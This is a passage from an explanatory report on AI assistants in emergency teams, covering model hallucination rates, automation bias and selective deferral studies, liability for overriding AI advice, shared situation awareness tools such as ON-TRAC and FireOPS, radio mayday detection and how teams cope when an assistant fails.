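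Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields including health, law and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis separately reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

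A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. The test's net score is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, so it is possible to work out approximately what each did with 100 questions:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
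|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 65 |
| Wrong | 5 | 17 |
| Partial or no answer | 36 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than the other model, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. For a team that can't check the answers, the model that declines more often may be safer, even though it will be less helpful. Both models answered from memory, so these figures don't predict how either would perform if given the resuscitation guideline.

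A low guessing rate also wouldn't have helped the girl, because the assistant calculated her dose rather than guessing it. The calculation was right but used the wrong weight, and nothing would have indicated the error unless the assistant compared the weight with her age.

### Silence when the AI is unsure

An assistant that can recognise its doubtful advice could withhold it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians who treated written cases of breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. The clinicians did the first three cases alone. In the next six, one group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place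 of the wrong predictions.

These are the results for the conditions where the AI's prediction was likely to mislead:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The first two columns show automation bias in doctors and other clinicians who regularly treat such patients. Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to normal, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when the AI misled them. They seem to have taken "no prediction" to mean "probably no disease", although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

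In an exploratory comparison, clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed 2 percentage points more treatments when the AI deferred, compared with 13 points more for those who hadn't. This suggests that practice could help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians.

An assistant with two conflicting weights for the girl should therefore tell the team instead of staying silent: "I can't check doses. I have two weights, 10 and 20." The team then knows that the assistant isn't checking doses and that it needs the correct weight to resume.

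A team that rehearses only with a correct assistant practises agreeing with it. A hospital can find out how its own staff respond to an error by secretly entering the wrong weight before a rehearsal. It should record whether the manikin gets 0.1 or 0.2 mg, who questions the weight, and how long that takes. Ohio State University reports that Morey and colleagues want such tests to cover good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

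### Who answers for the decision

Regulators already treat time pressure as a reason for caution. In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance, revised in January 2026, excludes software for time-critical decisions from this exemption because a clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. Software that analyses medical signals isn't exempt either. An assistant that interprets the girl's heart rhythm and checks her drugs during the arrest would therefore probably count as a medical device.

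Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on the system too much), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. AI in medical devices is generally high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these requirements to such devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028.

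Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to tick a box showing that they understood what the AI's silence meant, and many apparently misread it anyway. The ability to override also helps little when someone has four seconds and no way to check the weight. A hospital could satisfy the wording of such a rule and still have a team that makes an error by following the assistant.

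Neither set of rules settles who is to blame if the girl gets the wrong dose. Courts in many countries ask whether a clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have in the same situation. Under that standard, a clinician isn't automatically protected by following the AI's advice or automatically negligent for overriding it. The hospital may share the blame for the wrong weight, and the supplier for software that accepted it without a check, but the leader will probably still have to explain the dose.

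| | The assistant was right | The assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leader followed it | There is little to explain | The leader has to explain why nobody checked |
| The leader overrode it | The record shows a warning that the leader rejected | The leader was right, but has to prove it if the patient dies |

A leader who thinks about this during an emergency may decide it is safer to agree with the AI. Clinicians in both parts of the trauma study worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing, and those in the design interviews were especially concerned about recommendations that are kept in the patient's record. Mastrianni and colleagues point to the argument that such a system can take authority away from a doctor without taking on responsibility. If the girl dies after receiving the correct 0.2 mg, her record will show that Dr Okafor gave twice what the AI recommended.

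The hospital can reduce this pressure with a written policy that the leader may overrule the assistant by giving a short reason, and that an override isn't evidence of a mistake. The policy should also protect Maria if she follows the leader's order after checking the weight. Fire services and software companies need similar rules, although a dispute over a software outage is more likely to be about money than about a death.

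The assistant also has to write its log in a way that is fair to people who disagree with it. The entry "Assistant objected to 0.2 mg, leader overrode" makes Dr Okafor look reckless. A slightly longer entry, "Assistant objected to 0.2 mg using a weight of 10 kg, father gave 20 kg, leader confirmed 0.2 mg", shows that the leader was right.

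## Keeping a shared picture of the emergency

The wrong weight was dangerous because nobody at the bedside was reading the record that contained it, although anyone there could have seen that the girl weighed more than 10 kg. An AI assistant can store more facts about an emergency than any one person can remember, but this helps the team only if people can see which facts the assistant is using and still know enough to notice a mistake.

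### Who knows what

Situation awareness is one person's grasp of events. The usual definition, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. Dr Shah, who is managing the girl's airway, may feel the ventilation bag getting harder to squeeze, suspect a collapsed lung and expect the girl's oxygen level to fall, but nobody else will know this until Dr Shah tells them.

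A shared mental model is the team's common understanding of the situation, the plan and who does what. If everyone expects the next dose of adrenaline at ten minutes, a team member can have it ready before anyone asks. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) points out that teams without such a model have to talk much more, which time pressure may make impossible.

Transactive memory is knowing who knows what. Dr Okafor needn't remember what Maria has injected, as long as Dr Okafor knows to ask Maria.

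| | What can go wrong in the girl's case | What the AI assistant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | The assistant has an old weight or misses a dose | Take in new facts, and show the source and age of each one |
| Shared mental model | The assistant times the next dose for ten minutes while the leader plans to give it at nine | Show its version of the situation and the plan where everyone can check it |
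| Transactive memory | Everyone thinks the assistant is tracking what Maria injects, but it can't see her | State what it is tracking and what it can't perceive, and know whom to ask |

### Briefing the assistant

The team has to tell the assistant, as it would a new colleague, who is in command, who has which job and which local guideline applies. Nobody has time for this briefing during a cardiac arrest, so most of it should happen at the start of the shift. Paramedics already do something similar. One told Hou and colleagues that partners who have never worked together should explain early how they like to do things.

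The assistant should state its role and what it can't observe in the same conversation: "I time the cycles and check doses. I can hear you but not see you. I don't know what's in a syringe unless someone tells me." This takes about 12 seconds. When the girl arrives, the assistant can state the fact it is most likely to have wrong: "I have her weight as 20 kilos."

During the arrest, a short list on the wall screen can show the facts the assistant is using, such as "20 kg, from father" and "Adrenaline 0.2 mg, Maria confirmed". The list should distinguish an order from a dose that someone has given, and show "unknown" where the assistant has no information. A visible list also makes it easier to object. In the Zurich study, the better teams tended to speak up after consulting the machine.

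### Timers, records and a 15-second recap

With timers and a running record, people don't have to remember when things happened. Ambulance staff told Hou and colleagues that they have to keep much of what they know about a patient in their heads until they reach the hospital, and that some of it gets lost. But keeping a record doesn't ensure that people take it in, so somebody also has to say the main points aloud.

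Like other routine messages, a recap should wait until just after a rhythm check. Eight minutes into the arrest, the assistant could say:

"We're eight minutes in, and there's no shockable rhythm. She's had two adrenaline doses of 0.2 milligrams each, the last at six minutes, and the next is due at ten. Her father says she weighs 20 kilos. We still don't know her potassium, and we haven't found the cause. What have I got wrong?"

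Saying this aloud takes about 15 seconds at 150 words a minute. It includes the weight so that the girl's father can correct it if it's wrong. It also includes what the team doesn't know, which may prompt someone to follow up on the potassium result. The final question is worded to allow for a mistake, so it is easier to answer honestly than "Is that right?".

A recap after every rhythm check would take up an eighth of each two-minute cycle. A recap after every second or third check is probably enough, with an extra one when the plan changes.

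Someone who arrives late can usually read the same facts on the screen without interrupting the leader. A new commander also needs to know which orders are unfinished, which causes the team has ruled out and what the assistant has permission to do. The outgoing commander should summarize all this when handing over command, while the assistant listens for omissions. In the outage, the assistant can keep a summary at the top of the incident channel, so that engineers who join the call late don't all ask what has happened.

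### ON-TRAC

A Dutch hospital keeps much of this shared picture on a whiteboard. In *Getting ON-TRAC*, Mommers, Wulterkens and colleagues (2025) describe the magnetic board they designed, which measures 85 by 60 cm. A team member uses it to record the resuscitation as it happens. It has sections for key times, the patient's history, treatments in two-minute blocks, possible causes and local information such as phone numbers. The board is meant to get the team to share information and think about the plan together. It doesn't recommend treatment, and the team makes every decision.

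Thirty groups tried versions of the board in simulated arrests, and their mistakes are useful to anyone designing an AI's display. Some people ticked a possible cause to show they had considered it, while others thought the tick meant the patient had it. The designers replaced ticks with "yes" and "no" for people to circle. The letter A could mean adrenaline or amiodarone, another drug used in cardiac arrest, so the designers switched to the names epinephrine and Cordarone.

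The hospital then trained 300 people and surveyed staff, who rated the board's effect on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave it 3.82 for communication, 3.94 for mental load and 4.25 for documentation. Observers watched ten resuscitations. All ten teams used the board to think through the cause of the arrest, and the observers thought it helped nine of them follow the guideline.

These results are encouraging but weak. Only 84 of 247 people answered the survey, and just 53 had used the board in a real resuscitation. There was no comparison group, and some of the ten observed cases were simulations. *Getting ON-TRAC* describes the survey as coming after one year, but it began in January 2024, the month after the design tests ended, so either a date is wrong or staff had used the final version for only weeks.

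One nurse complained that the leader's orders kept interrupting the writing on the board, so information went missing. An AI assistant could help by recording an order while the nurse is busy with another. But the person who writes on the board has to take in the information first, an advantage that a screen full of automatically recorded text may lack.

### Where people look when a language model guides them

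In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) tracked the eyes of 13 people playing a computer game. The players moved through rooms with locked doors and fires to rescue victims whose health was declining. Each played three rounds of up to 15 minutes, two with a language model and one without. In the rounds with the model, they could press a key to get written directions and see the victims' health for five seconds.

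The model's help raised the players' scores and the number of victims they saved per move, but did not significantly increase the total number saved. Players lost points for picking up decoys or dead victims, so much of the gain in score probably came from avoiding those. The health display alone might have achieved this, because players without the model never saw it.

Players also looked at the scene less and at the chat window more. The share of time that novices spent looking at the scene apparently fell by about 18 percentage points, compared with 7 for experts:

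18.4 − 11.4 = 7.0

Oveisi and Manjunatha suggest that experts kept checking the advice against the scene, while novices relied on it. However, the "experts" were players who had done better on two short tests of visual attention, not rescuers. The model also wasn't set up to give wrong advice, so the experiment can't show who would have caught an error. It does show that people have to look away from the scene to read written guidance, a drawback designers should expect. For the girl's team, this is a reason to give the recap aloud.

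### Tracking crews, air and time at a fire

A fire commander's picture of the crews inside a building comes mostly from what people report. NIOSH, the US institute that investigates firefighters' deaths, recommends a system that shows where everyone is and what they are doing.

A fire in Buffalo, New York, in March 2023 showed the need for a shared picture of the emergency. CDC's *Career Firefighter Dies While Trapped during Overpressure Events in a Mixed-Use Structure* (2026) describes what happened. At 10:06, the commander ordered everyone out. An officer had tapped a firefighter on the shoulder and walked to the door, assuming the firefighter was following. At 10:07, a violent burst of fire and gas pushed the officer out of the building. The firefighter called a mayday, the distress call for a firefighter in trouble, while the commander was talking on the radio. The commander then reported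 that "everyone is okay at this time". More maydays followed, and the dispatcher passed the alarm to the commander at 10:08. A crew found the firefighter tangled in debris at 10:17, but a second burst a minute later forced the crew to leave, and the firefighter died.

FireRescue1's *4 missed maydays, safety lapses flagged in N.Y. LODD* reports four missed maydays (CDC counts three) and says that nobody called for an emergency headcount after the crews came out. An assistant listening to the radio might have told the commander about the first mayday up to a minute sooner. It could also have listed the crews that hadn't confirmed they were out, which would have contradicted the report that everyone was okay. It is impossible to know whether this would have saved the firefighter. The assistant would not have known that the crews had broken doors and windows and met intense heat, because they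 didn't report any of it.

Several organisations are working on AI that listens for distress calls. Fire Fighting in Canada's *Cover Stories* (2025) describes a Halifax project in which a model listens for maydays and alerts the commander by sound or vibration, but gives no test results. The police news site Police1 describes a dispatch product that transcribes every radio channel and alerts dispatchers to keywords such as "mayday". Motorola Solutions' *Finding clarity in a crisis* (2026) announces a similar system that transcribes emergency calls and radio traffic and summarises events. Before buying such a system, a fire service should test it on its own recordings and count missed maydays and false alarms.

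Radio is difficult for speech recognition. *SeaAlert* (2026) added simulated radio noise to artificial distress calls from ships and found word error rates of 29.6% in moderate noise and 36.2% in heavy noise. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. In *EgoEMS* (2025), the best of four systems had a rate of 31% on ten samples of ambulance crews' speech. Newer systems may do better. A mayday is also easier to catch than most messages because the caller says the word three times. If a system missed each one 36% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would miss all three about 5% of the time:

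0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.05

The real figure would be higher, because noise that hides one word often hides the next. A misheard number is more likely to cause a mistake than a misheard word, so the assistant should get air readings from sensors rather than from speech.

Air needs constant tracking. According to Firehouse's *NIOSH Cites Issues in Spring Valley, NY, LODD in Assisted Living Facility* (2024), a firefighter who died in 2021 had run out of air while searching for a victim. The estimate of remaining time depends on how hard someone is breathing. Suppose the firefighter upstairs has 60 bar of pressure left and uses 10 bar a minute:

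60 ÷ 10 = 6 minutes

If the sensor then loses its connection for a minute while the firefighter drags someone and uses 15 bar a minute, the true figure is:

(60 − 15) ÷ 15 = 3 minutes

The way out takes four minutes. An assistant that only counted down from six would still show five, so it has to show how old the reading is and ask the commander to radio for a new one.

Fire chiefs worry about giving commanders even more information to absorb. Andy Tam leads a US government project to predict flashover, the moment when nearly everything in a room ignites. Tam told Fire Fighting in Canada that a tablet would be too much for commanders and an assistant speaking through headphones would be better. Montreal's fire chief also questioned whether more sensor data would be too much.

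### FireOPS

Austrian volunteer firefighters built the FireOPS system for themselves, and 132 brigades had installed it by May 2026. According to *FireOPS* (Wallner, Riegler and colleagues, 2026), the system alerts volunteers on their phones, and they reply whether they are coming. Commanders get a live map of incidents, crews, vehicles, water sources and weather, an overview of which towns are busiest, and manuals for the situation at hand. An AI assistant that searches about 27,000 fire-service documents is still in development, and its developers haven't yet measured how often it makes things up.

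FireOPS mainly gives a picture of the district. Wallner and colleagues don't describe it tracking individual firefighters inside a building or their air supply, so it would not have warned the commander at the house fire.

FireOPS had its main test during a flood in September 2024, when the district handled 233 incidents in four days. The project team judged the shared map to be the system's most useful contribution. Volunteers couldn't yet reply to alerts through FireOPS, so commanders had to phone stations to find out how many people were available. Wallner and colleagues say they did not run a controlled evaluation. Vehicles across the district took a median of nine minutes to arrive, but this figure includes brigades without FireOPS, so it can't be used to judge whether the system helped.

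The flood records also show that automatic logs can be unreliable. In 373 of 375 vehicle records, the departure time was identical to the alert time, apparently because software had copied it. Arrival times were missing for 30% of vehicles, since crews had to press a button to record them. Copied times are harder to spot than missing ones because they look like real data, so an assistant should leave a time blank if it doesn't have one.

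### What ambulance staff asked for

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American ambulance staff about what AI could do for them. When asked to imagine an AI that was always right, the staff suggested that it could transcribe speech, record when things happened, keep track of completed steps, calculate doses and double-check drugs before someone gives them. Most of these are ways of keeping a shared picture of the emergency. When the staff discussed real systems, 19 worried about accuracy, 15 about extra work or distraction, and 10 about errors that start with bad data.

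Hou and colleagues recommend that AI should only collect data, without prompting anyone, during the most serious emergencies. They argue that staff rarely imagined using AI during assessment and treatment, but 10 of the 11 suggested uses in their table cover those stages. An assistant that followed their advice would also give no warning of a tenfold overdose. It makes more sense to hold back routine prompts and keep urgent warnings.

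### Whether the team loses its own picture

People may stop keeping track of the emergency themselves if the assistant does it for them. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor an automated system notice failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves. Some of the studies that Mommers and colleagues reviewed found that a shared screen reduced the team's situation awareness because it distracted people or they fixated on it.

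But the comparison should be with what teams know now. The Buffalo commander had no AI and still lost track of a firefighter. In a resuscitation, the team already depends on a record that one nurse usually keeps. Inexperienced leaders may have little attention left for keeping track of events. In the virtual-reality cardiac arrests in *Elucidating cognitive processes in cardiac arrest team leaders*, novices reported a median mental load of 80, compared with 53 for experts. In one study in the ON-TRAC review, teams with a shared screen talked less about the patient's status and more about treatment, which is probably an improvement.

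The objection is strongest for facts that people would need immediately if the assistant failed. Firefighters should keep checking their own gauges, and each officer should keep counting the crew. At the bedside, Dr Okafor could give every other recap from memory while the assistant listens for mistakes. This takes no longer than hearing the assistant give the recap, and it shows whether the leader still knows what is going on.

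A hospital can test whether team members still share a picture of the emergency by stopping a rehearsal without warning, covering the screens and asking everyone for the patient's weight, the time of the last adrenaline dose and the next step. If teams with the assistant do worse than teams without it, they are relying on it too much.

### When the assistant fails

One ambulance worker predicted that if an AI lost its connection in the field, "no one's ever going to take it out again". Hou and colleagues recommend that the main functions work offline and that the system announce what it has lost. A crashed assistant can't do this, and a frozen screen is more dangerous than a blank one because it still looks current. A separate, simple program should therefore monitor the assistant and raise the alarm if it crashes.

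FireOPS receives alerts both by radio and through a government server, so they still arrive if one fails. If a station loses its connection to the central system, its own computer keeps showing alarms and updates the shared record later. Phones still depend on the central system and the mobile network, and nobody has yet measured how much the second alert route helps.

The team also needs to know who takes over each job. If the girl's assistant fails, the alarm should say "Assistant offline. Nobody is checking doses." The nurse who keeps the record takes over the timing, using the wall clock and a paper sheet or whiteboard already in the room. Maria and Dr Shah check each dose together. At the house fire, the commander asks every crew for an air reading and a headcount straight away, because the figures on the screen are no longer updating.

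An assistant that restarts after a failure may give reminders based on an outdated record. Suppose it fails at nine minutes, Maria gives adrenaline at ten, and the assistant restarts at eleven. The last dose in its record was at six minutes, so it will announce that another is overdue. Before it resumes any reminders, it should say "I missed two minutes. What did you give?" and wait for the answer.

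In the outage, the assistant may fail for the same reason as the shop if both run on the same servers. The company should host the assistant elsewhere and keep a copy of the incident record that people can open without it. If the assistant comes back partway through a repair, it should read what the engineers have changed and get the commander's approval again before changing anything.
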